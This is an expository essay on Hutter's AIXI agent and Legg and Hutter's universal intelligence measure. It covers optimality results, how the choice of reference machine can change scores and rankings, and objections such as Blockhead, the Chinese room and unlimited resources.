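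Each program q is a possible environment, and shorter programs weigh more. The sum leaves out any program that would have produced different perceptions from those the agent has received, so learning needs no separate step. The programs are deterministic, but the mixture also covers games of chance. A fair coin appears as a large family of programs, each with a different run of tosses written into it. Every extra toss adds one bit to the program and halves its weight, which matches the toss's probability of one half. Hutter showed that this sum agrees, up to a constant factor, with a weighted sum over probabilistic environments.

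Σ and max alternate because the environment and the agent take turns. Each Σ represents a move by the environment, which the agent can't control, so the agent averages over the possible perceptions. Each max represents a move by the agent, which assumes it will choose the best action when the time comes. Each max is to the right of the sums over earlier perceptions, so the agent's later actions can depend on what it has seen. "Argmax" returns the best action, while "max" returns only that action's value.

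The horizon m is the last round whose reward the agent counts. Hutter thought it was the only setting in the definition that matters much. He expected the choice of reference machine to have a slight effect. In his thesis, Legg instead discounted future rewards and let m grow without limit.

AIXI is uncomputable because ξ is, and even if ξ's values were given, the search would take far too long. With two possible actions, ten possible perceptions and a horizon of 20 rounds, the equation covers 20²⁰ sequences of actions and perceptions, or about 10²⁶.

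### One decision

Suppose only two environments remain possible, each with a left and a right button. The left button always gives a reward of 0.4 in both. The right button always gives 0 in the first environment, whose program has 3 bits, and 1 in the second, whose program has 4 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/16, so the agent assigns a probability of two thirds to the first environment and one third to the second.

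With a horizon of one round, the left button is worth 0.4 and the right button 1/3, so the agent presses left.

With a horizon of two rounds, pressing left first is worth at most 0.8, because the first press reveals nothing and the agent may as well press left again. If it presses right first, then with probability 2/3 it gets nothing, learns that the environment is mean, and presses left for a total of 0.4. With probability 1/3 it gets 1, learns that the environment is generous, and presses right again for a total of 2. The average is about 0.93, so the agent presses right first.

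An agent that had to choose both presses in advance would do best by pressing left twice, for 0.8, and would never try the right button. AIXI explores here without a separate rule for curiosity, because the equation lets its second choice depend on the first result.

### Which came first

Hutter's 2000 paper opens with a scale of systems that runs from crystals through viruses, plants and apes to humans, and perhaps beyond them to AI systems. He wanted to order all agents in this way, and asked whether any agent would rank highest.

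Hutter first defined AIXI and then what he called the intelligence order relation. One agent ranks at least as high as another if, in every round and after every possible history, it can expect at least as much future reward under ξ. AIXI ranks highest because it maximises that expected reward. Hutter said he believed, but had not proved, that the relation was a reliable order of intelligence.

Legg saw the weakness in starting with an agent and then defining the standard. Anyone can construct a standard under which a given agent is the best, so there must be some other reason to call it a standard of intelligence. He therefore started from the psychologists' definitions, turned them into a formula, and arrived at what he called an alternate characterisation of Hutter's relation.

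Υ is similar to Hutter's relation, but it gives every agent a number, so any two agents can be compared. Hutter's relation ranks one agent above another only if it does at least as well after every history. If one agent starts better and another recovers better from an early setback, the relation ranks neither above the other, though one may still have a higher Υ.

Legg and Hutter wrote that they originally derived Υ from the order relation, which Hutter had constructed to reflect the equations for AIXI. Their argument from informal definitions therefore justifies a formula whose outline they already had. It can still be a good justification, but AIXI's top score on Υ is not independent evidence that either AIXI or Υ captures intelligence.

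In the preface to his thesis, Legg explained chapter by chapter which work was his and which was Hutter's. AIXI and its main optimality theorems are Hutter's, and the chapter on them is Legg's introduction for readers who found Hutter's accounts too mathematical. Legg's own work includes the formula for Υ, the survey of definitions of intelligence, the harder proofs about the limits of computable predictors and the closing discussion of future machines. For a chapter on a new learning rule, Legg went through a collection of Hutter's unpublished handwritten notes, checked the proofs, and chose the most promising candidate to program and test. He also worked on a problem Hutter had left open, which was to identify the kinds of environment in which an agent like AIXI learns to behave optimally.

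### Does AIXI attain the maximum?

In 2007, Legg and Hutter wrote that AIXI has the highest possible Υ. This does not quite follow from the usual definition of AIXI, which uses a different set of environments.

Υ sums over computable measures, in which the probabilities of all possible next perceptions add up to exactly 1. AIXI's mixture covers a larger class, the enumerable semimeasures. "Enumerable" means that a program can approximate each probability ever more closely from below, though there may be no way to tell how close it has come. In a semimeasure, the probabilities may add up to less than 1. For example, a lamp might be on with probability 0.5 and off with probability 0.3, which leaves 0.2 for no perception. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter suggested reading the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends or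 the agent dies, although the mathematics doesn't depend on this reading.

The larger class is used because a program can list all the enumerable semimeasures, which makes ξ itself a member of the class. No program can list exactly the computable measures, because no general procedure can weed out the programs that never produce their next output.

The additional environments can change what AIXI does. Suppose the environments in Υ make going left worth 0.30 and going right worth 0.28, and the additional environments add 0.02 to left and 0.05 to right. AIXI goes right, which totals 0.33 against 0.32 for left, but an agent that maximised Υ would go left.

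There are two ways to make the claim that AIXI scores highest true. In his thesis, Legg changed the agent to a "modified AIXI" that has no discount and considers only environments whose total reward is at most 1. If its mixture is the one in the formula for Υ, it has the highest score by construction. Leike and Hutter changed the score by summing over all enumerable semimeasures with a discount, which gives ordinary AIXI the highest score. Neither change shows how far ordinary AIXI falls below the maximum of Υ as Legg and Hutter first defined it.

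Without the discount, there may also be no best agent. In one possible game, an agent can stop once, receiving a reward of 1 − 1/k if it stops in round k and nothing if it never stops. The total reward never exceeds 1, so the game belongs in Υ, but no strategy is best because stopping one round later always gives a slightly higher reward. The existence of a best agent for the whole weighted sum therefore needs a proof, and Legg's formula for the upper limit assumes that one exists. This matters little, because some agent always comes as close to the limit as one likes. In Leike and Hutter's version, the discount guarantees that an optimal agent exists.

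### An optimality that every agent has

Which agent scores highest depends on how the score weights the environments, so Hutter also looked for guarantees that would hold whatever the weights. One was Pareto optimality, a term from economics. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI has this property. His 2002 paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* extended the proof to any agent that maximises reward under a weighted mixture of any set of environments.

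Legg pointed out that AIXI's Pareto optimality doesn't rule out the possibility that all general agents, including AIXI, typically perform poorly. Leike and Hutter later proved that when the set of environments contains all computable ones, every agent is Pareto optimal, even one that always takes the same action. If a second agent beats the first in some environment, there must be a history after which the two choose different actions. A computable environment can reproduce this history, then give a reward of 1 forever after the first agent's action and 0 forever after any other. The second agent does worse than the first in that environment, so it doesn't dominate the first.

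Hutter also proved a stronger version, balanced Pareto optimality, which means that switching to any other agent brings weighted losses at least as large as the weighted gains. Leike and Hutter treat this as equivalent to having the highest Υ, so it depends on the reference machine, as Υ does.

### Learning to be optimal

A more demanding test compares AIXI with an agent that knows the environment from the start. Hutter showed that this comparison can be unfair to any learner. In his "heaven and hell" example, the first action leads to either full reward or no reward for ever, and nothing tells the agent which action is which. The informed agent always chooses the rewarding action, but a learner has to guess, and for every guess there is an environment in which it is wrong.

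The test therefore needs to exclude such traps and allow time to learn. An agent is self-optimising in an environment if, with probability 1, its expected future reward, divided by the total remaining discount, converges to that of the informed agent. Each agent's expected reward depends on its own history, so a learner stuck in hell gets no credit for doing as well as possible there.

Hutter's main theorem is that if any agent is self-optimising throughout a class of environments, then so is the agent that maximises reward under a mixture of the environments in that class. So to show that such an AIXI-like agent succeeds in a class, it is enough to find one agent that does, even a crude one.

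Legg used this in the third chapter of his thesis, which sorts environments by how much of the past affects the next perception. The central class is the Markov decision process, in which the next perception depends only on the last observation and the latest action. Such a process is ergodic if there is some way of acting that always lets the agent reach every observation again, and the times at which each can return don't follow a fixed cycle. An agent in an ergodic process can always recover from its mistakes. The heaven and hell environment is a Markov decision process, but it isn't ergodic.

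| Class | Example | Can one agent be self-optimising throughout? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent trials | A die that pays 1 for a six | Yes, since actions have no effect |
| Bandits | A slot machine with several arms, each with its own fixed odds | Yes |
| Classification | Naming a patient's disease from medical measurements | Yes |
| Ergodic Markov decision processes | Moving a pebble either way round a 20-cell board by the throw of a die | Yes |
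| Repeated games of fixed length | Chess, match after match | Yes, after a conversion |
| Function maximisation | Finding the input with the highest output | Yes |
| All Markov decision processes | Heaven and hell | No |
| Sequence prediction | Guessing the digits of π | Not in general |

Legg proved that independent trials, bandits and classification problems are all ergodic Markov decision processes. Repeated games are not, because some observations, such as an opening position, occur only at fixed points in a match. He converted them by treating a whole match as one round, with a single action that lists all the agent's moves. An agent that lists its moves in advance can't respond to its opponent, but the argument works if the single action is instead a complete strategy with a reply to every possible position, since a game of fixed length has only finitely many such strategies.

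No predictor succeeds on every sequence, because for any predictor there is a sequence whose next symbol is always the one the predictor considers least likely. But if the sequences must come from computable distributions and the predictor need not be computable, Solomonoff's predictor is self-optimising. Legg reported that researchers expected AIXI to match Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors, but that nobody had proved it. The best known bound was exponentially worse and covered only deterministic sequences.

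Legg argued that the variety of these classes supports the claim that AIXI is superintelligent. The theorem supports a weaker claim, because it covers only an agent whose mixture contains just the class in question. An agent for bandits, for example, has to know from the start that it is facing a bandit. AIXI's mixture contains every computable environment, including both versions of heaven and hell, and no agent can be self-optimising across all of those. When Legg and Hutter wrote that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can, they attributed to AIXI a result about agents specialised for a single class.

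The theorem also gives no general rate of learning. Legg's example is a room with N buttons, only one of which gives a reward. With a million buttons, it takes only about 20 bits to specify the right one, yet an agent that has to try them one by one will press about 500,000 wrong buttons on average. By comparison, Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error for a sequence with 20 bits of complexity is below 7. In general, the number of mistakes can grow as 2 to the power of K(μ), while Solomonoff's bound grows only in proportion to K(μ). A cleverer agent could not avoid this. Legg called the lack of better bounds a significant weakness of the theory.

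### Why AIXI can stop exploring

In 2000, Hutter expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no other program could solve problems or learn significantly faster. But according to Leike and Hutter, Laurent Orseau showed in papers from 2010 and 2013 that AIXI does not behave optimally in every computable environment, even in the long run.

This can happen in the two-button example if the generous environment has a 10-bit program instead of a 4-bit one. The generous environment's probability then falls to 1 in 129, and trying the right button is worth the risk only if the agent's horizon is at least 86 rounds. An agent that always looks 20 rounds ahead will press the left button forever. That button gives a reward of 0.4 in both environments, so the agent never learns which one it is in. If it is in the generous one, it will get 0.4 per round when it could have had 1.

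All the while, AIXI predicts its rewards perfectly, expecting 0.4 and getting 0.4. Hutter had proved that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own behaviour converges to the truth, but the proof covers only the actions AIXI takes, so it may never learn what other actions would have brought. Solomonoff's predictor doesn't have this problem, because it sees the next symbol whatever it guessed.

A longer horizon helps in this example. Leike and Hutter note that if the mixture contains only ergodic Markov decision processes and the horizon grows without limit, the agent becomes optimal. But they showed that when the mixture contains all computable environments, an unfortunate choice of reference machine can keep AIXI pulling an inferior arm of a bandit indefinitely.

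Researchers have also tried to build the missing exploration into the agent. In 2011, Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent can make its shortfall from optimal behaviour in each round shrink to zero in every computable environment. BayesExp, an agent that Lattimore described in his 2013 thesis, meets the weaker standard that the average shortfall shrink to zero. It does this with any reference machine by adding bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent like AIXI.

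Leike and Hutter doubted that this was a good standard either. It compares an agent with the best performance possible from its current position, so an agent can meet it by walking into a trap where every action is equally bad. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be dangerous or to greatly reduce its reward. They concluded that every remaining optimality result for AIXI was either trivial or dependent on the reference machine, and they left open what a good standard for general agents would be.

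## How the choice of reference machine changes the score

Every weight in Υ depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter did not say which universal computer to use as that machine. There are infinitely many, and an environment with a short program on one may need a long program on another. The choice matters a great deal for Υ, although it hardly matters for most purposes because of a result called the invariance theorem.

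### The invariance theorem

Take two universal machines, A and B. Because A is universal, some program makes it behave exactly like B, much as an emulator lets a modern computer run games written for an old console. If that emulator is c bits long, any program for B will run on A with the emulator in front of it. An emulator of d bits does the same job in the other direction. So for every object x:

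K(x) on A ≤ K(x) on B + c

K(x) on B ≤ K(x) on A + d

The constants c and d depend on the two machines but not on x. If a string has a complexity of a million bits, a 200-bit emulator makes almost no difference. Similarly, when Solomonoff's method predicts a deterministic computable sequence, the limit on its errors is proportional to the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine raises that limit by only a fixed amount.

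In Υ, adding a constant to K multiplies the weight by a constant factor. If each machine can emulate the other with a 10-bit program, each weight can rise or fall by a factor of up to 1,024. An agent's score also changes by at most that factor, because every term in the sum is zero or positive.

That doesn't guarantee that rankings stay the same, because one agent's score may rise while another's falls. The theorem guarantees the order of two agents only if one scores more than 2^(c+d) times as much as the other. With 10-bit emulators, that factor is about a million, and scores are rarely that far apart. Some environments pay the full reward whatever the agent does, and if one of them has a 20-bit program, every agent scores at least about a millionth. No agent scores above 1, so the guarantee would never apply.

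### A reversed ranking

The earlier example had three environments with complexities of 3, 5 and 8 bits. The generalist earned 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 in them, and the specialist earned 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0. Suppose that on a second machine the complexities are 8, 5 and 3 bits.

| Agent | Υ on the first machine (3, 5, 8 bits) | Υ on the second machine (8, 5, 3 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.1125 + 0.0063 + 0.0004 = 0.119 | 0.0035 + 0.0063 + 0.0125 = 0.022 |
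| Specialist | 0.0125 + 0.0031 + 0.0039 = 0.020 | 0.0004 + 0.0031 + 0.1250 = 0.129 |

The generalist's score goes from six times the specialist's to about a sixth of it, although both agents behave as before. No complexity has changed by more than 5 bits, so the example is consistent with the invariance theorem.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in their 2007 article that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, although the theorem gives some protection. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity, for instance by restricting its number of internal states and symbols. They expected that switching from one simple machine to another would have only a minor effect for highly intelligent agents. They also thought that their ranking of simple agents was not very sensitive to "natural" choices of machine. They proved neither claim, and they acknowledged that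 nobody had found an elegant way to single out one machine.

### A machine that favours one environment

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) examines what happens when there is no limit on the choice of reference machine. It proves that for any environment, there is a universal machine that gives that environment a weight of 1/2 and all the others together almost none.

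Suppose the chosen environment is chess. On the new machine, the one-bit program "1" produces chess. Programs that start with between one and ten zeros followed by a 1 never finish. If a program starts with eleven zeros, the machine skips them and runs the rest as an ordinary machine would. The new machine is universal because it can do everything the ordinary one can, with programs eleven bits longer. But chess now has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together weigh less than 0.0005.

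On this machine, a chess program that earns 0.9 of the available reward at chess and nothing elsewhere scores 0.45. An agent that earns nothing at chess and the full reward everywhere else scores less than 0.0005. Legg and Hutter expected Deep Blue to score very low, but here it would score close to the top.

AIXI can lose in the same way. Hibbard described an environment built from a table of everything AIXI might do in its first n rounds. The environment gives AIXI no reward in those rounds and gives a rival the full reward. On a machine that favours this environment, the rival can outscore AIXI. This doesn't contradict the claim that AIXI has the highest score, which applies only when the agent and the measure use the same reference machine.

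### Dogmatic machines

AIXI's mixture of environments also needs a reference machine, so a bad choice can damage the agent as well as the measure. Leike and Hutter used what they called the dogmatic prior to show how severe the damage can be.

The construction starts with any computable policy, called the "dogma", such as pressing the left button forever. It then adds an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows the dogma, but gives no more reward once the agent departs from it. The new mixture gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. Every environment in ξ still has some weight, so the new mixture is formally as universal as the old one.

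With ε = 0.01, the agent initially assigns about 99% probability to the punishing environment. That probability never changes while the agent obeys, because the punishing environment and ξ then predict exactly the same perceptions. Only disobeying could tell them apart, and disobeying has an expected value of at most about 0.01. If following the dogma has a higher expected value than that, the agent will obey.

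In the example of the two buttons, the left one always gives a reward of 0.4 and the right one might give 1. AIXI with a long enough horizon tries the right button, but with the dogma "always left" it never does. Leike and Hutter give a more extreme case, in which the agent earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit and the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI then follows the dogma and does worse than random guessing, which gets half the bits right. The threat works only if the agent values rewards beyond the next one. An AIXI that considers only the next reward succeeds at sequence prediction, because no later punishment can deter it.

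From this they derived several results about the score itself, using a version of Υ with discounted rewards:

- For any machine used to measure intelligence, one can build an AIXI on another machine that scores as close to the minimum as one likes. The dogma in this case is a computable policy that does almost as badly as possible.
- For any AIXI, one can choose a measuring machine on which it scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. It is enough to give nearly all the weight to a heaven-and-hell environment in which AIXI's first action is the one that leads to hell.
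- For any computable policy, one can choose a machine on which it scores within a hair of the maximum. This includes the policy of doing nothing.

A computable policy can score near the top or near the bottom, depending on the reference machine. The method that lowers AIXI's score can also lower the score of any agent that always starts with the same action. Sometimes the first action determines almost the entire score. If a heaven-and-hell environment has 99.9% of the weight, every agent whose first action is fixed scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001.

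Leike and Hutter also found a machine on which all agents get the same score if rewards stop counting after some fixed round. Suppose the cutoff is round 20 and the agent has two buttons. The machine treats the first 20 bits of every program as switches, one for each round. If the switch for a round is on, the machine swaps left and right before passing the action to the environment. All patterns of switches are equally likely, so pressing left has the same average effect as pressing right, and every agent gets the same expected reward.

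Pareto optimality is the only guarantee for AIXI that holds for every reference machine, but Leike and Hutter proved in the same paper that every agent has it, so it does not distinguish AIXI from other agents. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, but thought it might still serve as a gold standard for AI.

These results show what can go wrong on a badly chosen machine. The machine with the switches has no program of 20 bits or fewer, and it would have to be rebuilt for an agent with a longer life. Leike and Hutter called both constructions unnatural. They proved that no invariance theorem for AIXI can cover all universal machines, but they did not show that switching between two ordinary, simple machines would greatly change which agents count as intelligent. Legg and Hutter's hope was about simple machines, so these results do not refute it, though it remains unproven.

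### How many environments decide the score

Υ sums over infinitely many environments, but Hibbard pointed out that on any reference machine, a finite number of them determines all but a tiny part of an agent's score. This is because the weights add up to at most 1, so those far enough down the list add up to almost nothing. He worried that a weaker agent might get ahead through lucky early choices in a few simple environments, and that a better agent could never make up the difference in harder ones.

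Samuel Allen Alexander, an analyst at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who publishes on the theory of intelligence, wrote in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) that an agent's score is almost completely determined by its performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. He saw this as a bias towards agents that do well in simple environments.

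The first half of the claim is certain, because there are infinitely many environments and only finitely many programs of up to 100 bits. He did not prove the second half, and it can't hold on every machine. As the machine with the switches shows, a universal machine's shortest program can have 101 bits, and on such a machine environments of 100 bits or fewer contribute nothing. Even on an ordinary machine the figure needs an argument. An environment of 101 bits weighs less than 10^(−30), but there can be as many as 2^101 programs of that length, so together they might still matter. Hibbard's version is safer because it doesn't say where the cut-off falls.

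Legg and Hutter would not have called this a flaw, since they deliberately gave simple environments more weight. But it limits what "a wide range of environments" can mean, because a finite part of the infinite range determines the score to any given accuracy, and that part depends on the reference machine.

Alexander proposed comparing agents without weighting the environments, through an election in which the environments are the voters. Each environment counts as a vote for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, however small the difference. With finitely many voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem rules out any reasonable voting rule unless one voter is a dictator. With infinitely many voters, a reasonable rule without a dictator exists. It uses an ultrafilter, which specifies which sets of voters are large enough to win.

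This removes the bias towards simple environments, but different choices of ultrafilter, or of the list of environments, can still rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Logicians have also proved that nobody can write down a specific ultrafilter that avoids a dictator. Alexander accepted that his method is even further from practical computation than Υ. He regarded the variety of possible electorates as an advantage, because each might measure a different type of intelligence.

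### Should simple environments count for more?

Some critics reject Υ's preference for simplicity, whichever reference machine is used. Hibbard argued that programs in Solomonoff induction are possible answers, so Occam's razor favours short ones, whereas programs in Υ are more like exam questions. Longer programs tend to be harder questions, and an examiner might reasonably give those more marks.

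He also gave two replies. First, if there are infinitely many environments and their total weight is finite, the weights must approach zero as complexity grows. Second, if coin tosses generate the programs, short ones are more probable. The first reply is correct but shows only that the weights must eventually shrink, so it can't justify halving the weight for each extra bit. The second assumes that the environments an agent meets come from something like random programs, which is the point in dispute.

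Two economists, Jeff Dominitz of Rice University and Charles Manski of Northwestern University, made the broadest criticism. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they welcomed Legg and Hutter's effort to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejected their appeal to Occam's razor. They argued that "simplicity" is vague, that people interpret it very differently, and that hypothetical superintelligent machines might too. They knew of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real, however simplicity is defined.

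They allow that, in the theory of machine learning, a preference for simple models can help a program predict data it hasn't seen. But they cite a 2025 paper by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, who justified the preference as a means to good predictions without assuming that the truth is simple. Υ needs that assumption because it gives the most weight to simple environments.

Their complaint about vagueness is only partly right. Kolmogorov complexity measures simplicity exactly once someone has fixed the reference machine. The choice of machine is still vague, though, and the results of Hibbard and of Leike and Hutter show how much depends on it.

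They also argue that simple and complex things exist side by side in nature, where particles make up galaxies and people make up nations. This is weaker evidence against Υ, because a short program can generate something that looks complex, such as the digits of π. A universe full of galaxies might also count as simple if a few physical laws generate them.

The objection that the weighting lacks a foundation is harder to answer. Legg and Hutter's main reason for the weighting was that people generally consider Occam's razor the intelligent way to reason, and that IQ tests reward it. That supports a measure of how well an agent applies the razor, but it doesn't show that agents that apply it will do better in the real world.

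An intelligence measure that doesn't use Occam's razor to weight environments still needs some other way to weight them. Hibbard proved a version of the No Free Lunch theorem for environments that have a finite number of internal states and never return to a state they have left. If all such environments of a given size have equal weight, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards, because the past gives no information about the future. He concluded that a useful measure must favour environments in which agents can predict the future from the past.

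Dominitz and Manski would start from decision theory. A decision maker lists the possible states of the world and discards every "dominated" option, meaning one for which some other option does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. No rule for choosing among the remaining options is best overall, and they think the most one can ask is that the rule be reasonable. Leike and Hutter's theorem about Pareto optimality shows that if the options are whole agents and the states are all computable environments, no agent is dominated. The first step therefore eliminates no agents, and any ranking has to come from the choice of a reasonable rule. Υ is one such rule, but its weights are difficult to defend.

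### The search for a natural machine

One way to exclude rigged universal machines is to define what distinguishes them from the others. The most thorough attempt is *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* by Markus Müller, then a mathematician at the Technical University of Berlin. Müller began with a string of a million random bits, which has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000) on an ordinary machine. He then defined a "bad" machine that prints this string when its input is 0 and treats any input beginning with 1 as an ordinary program. The bad machine is universal, but it gives the string a probability of at least one half.

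Müller noticed that the bad machine can emulate the ordinary one with a single extra bit, while the ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to emulate the bad one. So perhaps unnatural machines are the ones that are hard to emulate. He imagined a random walk among all computers, in which random input bits turn each computer into an emulation of another. If the walk spent a fixed long-run share of its time at each computer, those shares would measure how natural each one is. One could then average over all machines instead of choosing one.

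Müller proved that the walk doesn't settle down. There is an endless chain of computers in which each is very likely to emulate the next, and the walk can move along this chain and never come back. He also gave a more general reason for the failure, which is that any computable renaming of the output strings turns one candidate for a natural machine into another that is just as good. He argued that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine would run into this ambiguity.

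His method does work for some restricted sets of computers, on which the walk has stable long-run shares. But the renaming problem also applies to these sets, so none of them is uniquely natural.

Leike and Hutter considered the more modest rule of accepting a machine only if it and some agreed standard machine can emulate each other with short programs. This excludes Müller's bad machine and Hibbard's chess machine, since an ordinary computer needs a long program to emulate either. Leike and Hutter pointed out that the rule only moves the problem to the choice of standard machine.

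A limit on emulator length also lets some bad machines through. By their estimates, the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 can emulate the original with about 7 bits. The length of the emulator in the other direction depends mainly on the length of the original machine's description of itself and the length of the dogma. A dogma as simple as "always press left" adds very little, so the limit protects AIXI better from complicated dogmas than from simple ones.

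Hibbard suggested writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and setting minimum and maximum program lengths. The minimum prevents a few very short programs from dominating the score. The numerical operations favour environments that resemble the physical world, where similar causes tend to have similar effects. This fix is practical enough to run as a test, but it is deliberately not neutral, and someone still has to choose the language and the limits.

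### Treating reward and punishment alike

Another approach is to allow any reference machine that is fair in some specific respect. Leike and Hutter had asked what properties a good reference machine should have, and Alexander and Hutter (2021) proposed one answer in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*.

Alexander and Hutter allow rewards between −1 and 1, so that environments can punish as well as reward. Every environment then has a "dual", which is identical except that each reward changes sign. Every agent also has a dual, which acts as the original would if each reward changed sign. If an agent gets a total reward of 0.3 in some environment, its dual gets −0.3 in the dual environment. They have to exclude environments where the total reward never settles on a value, such as one that gives 1 and −1 in turn forever.

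A machine is symmetric if every environment has the same complexity as its dual. To build one, Alexander and Hutter take any universal machine and add a bit to the front of each program to set whether the rewards keep or reverse their sign. They credit this method to Legg and Veness's *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which describes a practical test based on Υ. On a symmetric machine, an agent and its dual always have opposite scores. An agent that ignores its rewards is its own dual, so its score must be exactly 0. Any reward it happens to gain in one environment is cancelled by an equal loss in the dual environment, which has the same weight.

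This rules out one of the strangest results on rigged machines, in which Leike and Hutter made "do nothing" almost the most intelligent policy. On a symmetric machine, that policy always scores 0. Alexander and Hutter also set as an exercise a similar construction that yields machines on which renaming an agent's actions never changes its score. That deals with a small part of Müller's renaming problem.

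The requirement still lets a few environments dominate the score. Adding the extra bit to Hibbard's chess machine gives a symmetric machine that assigns a weight of 1/4 each to chess and to reversed chess, where losing is rewarded. A program like Deep Blue, which plays to win regardless of the reward, would score 0. But an agent that worked out in the first few games whether to win or lose could come close to the top score without being able to do anything else. Alexander and Hutter used a machine of this type, with nearly all the weight on one environment and its dual, to show that on some symmetric machines no program can reliably tell whether an agent's score is positive or negative.

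An agent that reliably collects punishments, and so scores below zero, could be as capable as one that reliably collects rewards, just as someone who gets every answer wrong in a true-or-false test must know the right answers. Alexander and Hutter suggested that ignoring the minus sign would give an equally valid measure. The unsigned score measures the ability to push rewards to an extreme in either direction, whereas the signed score measures performance.

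They also questioned whether dependence on the machine is a defect. There may be many kinds of intelligence, and one could measure each by choosing a suitable machine. To measure chess intelligence, one would use a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. This reading of the formula is consistent, but it turns Υ from one measure into a family of them. Legg and Hutter's addition to reinforcement learning was a fixed rule for choosing and weighting the tasks, and on this reading the researcher chooses the tasks again by choosing the machine.

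## Objections to measuring intelligence by reward and behaviour

Agreeing on a reference machine would fix the weights in Υ, but it would not show that an agent's total reward is a good sign of intelligence. Some critics think a test should assess how an agent works as well as what it does. Others think reward is a poor substitute for goals, or that a high score may reflect built-in knowledge more than an ability to learn.

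### Only behaviour counts

Υ depends on which actions an agent takes after each history, not on how it chooses them. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass the Turing test without, in his view, being intelligent. It stores a sensible reply to every conversation that could take place within the time limit, and answers by looking up the conversation so far. Philosophers now call it "Blockhead".

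A lookup table could also earn a high Υ. A finite number of environments determines almost all of any agent's score, so a finite table could list an excellent agent's action after every history that matters. Even with ten possible perceptions and a life of only 20 rounds, the table would need about 10¹⁹ entries.

Legg and Hutter concede that Block's argument applies to their measure, as it does to any test based only on external behaviour. They call their approach "unabashedly functional" and say they do not care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large lookup table. An agent with a high Υ can solve a huge range of problems, which is what they want machines to do.

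This reply doesn't refute Block, who was arguing about what intelligence is, and it gives someone who thinks the table unintelligent no new reason to change their mind. But his machine is only a weak objection to Υ as a measure of ability. To score highly, a table would need a good action for every sequence of mistakes and discoveries, including those in environments where an agent has to learn the rules. Such a table would have the ability its score indicates, although the intelligence used to work out the entries would belong to whoever filled in the table.

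Other researchers wanted to look inside the machine. David Dowe suggested that the Turing test also require the machine to hold a compressed representation of its subject, which would rule out a lookup table. Ricardo Gudwin thought that testers should examine a system's structures and algorithms. Either proposal would exclude Blockhead, but someone would then have to decide which internal structures count as intelligent, and nobody knows how to do that for an unfamiliar kind of machine.

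John Searle's "Chinese room" (1980) raises a similar problem about understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to choose which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to those that come in. His answers convince the Chinese speakers outside that he knows the language, but he understands none of the symbols. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand anything merely by running a program.

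Legg and Hutter answer that understanding matters to them only if it affects performance. They don't see how to define it if it has no measurable effect, and if it does, Υ already measures it in part, because the score covers performance in every well-defined situation. They say the same about consciousness, emotion and free will, without denying that these exist. In his thesis, Legg expects understanding, imagination and creativity to make a significant difference to how well an agent adapts.

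Searle could accept all of this, since his claim was that good performance does not prove understanding. The two positions conflict only if someone treats a high Υ as evidence that a machine understands or is conscious.

Legg also defends using the word "intelligence" in a technical sense. Someone who feels "full of energy" does not mean quite what a physicist means by energy, and this is no fault in the physics. He also recalls the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who had argued that heavier-than-air flight would fail. Once aeroplanes were in the air, Newcomb admitted that they moved at great speed but denied that they were flying. These comparisons show that a technical concept may depart from ordinary speech. But physicists kept their concept of energy because it let them explain and predict a great deal, and Υ would need to be justified in the same way.

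One objection is that some intelligence never shows in behaviour. Legg's examples are the physicist Stephen Hawking disconnected from his wheelchair and talking computer, and a child who rushes through an IQ test to go out and play. He replies that calling someone intelligent means that some reasonable test would bring out intelligent behaviour. A blind person may need an oral test, and the child may need a bribe. This is sensible, but the formula makes no such allowance. It scores a fixed rule for choosing actions and gives every agent the same incentive. The tester has to judge what counts as a reasonable set-up before applying Υ.

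### Unlimited time and memory

A limit on an agent's resources would rule out Block's table, and several researchers have put such a limit into their definitions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. The AI researcher Pei Wang defined it as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, also wrote of acting appropriately within limits of speed and complexity.

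Legg and Hutter consider adding a limit on computation to the definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited computation is an unavoidable part of reality, it applies to every agent and the definition need not mention it. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that people do not normally judge intelligence relative to resources. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not be considered more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

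The argument that a resource limit is superfluous does not work for Υ, because in Legg and Hutter's framework the agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits as long as the agent needs. A chess program that takes a second over each move gets the same score as one that takes a thousand years to choose the same moves. Limits on speed therefore have no effect on Υ, even though every real machine has them. One possible repair is to give each round a fixed length and treat silence as an action. A slow agent would then lose reward wherever speed mattered, and the formula could stay as it is.

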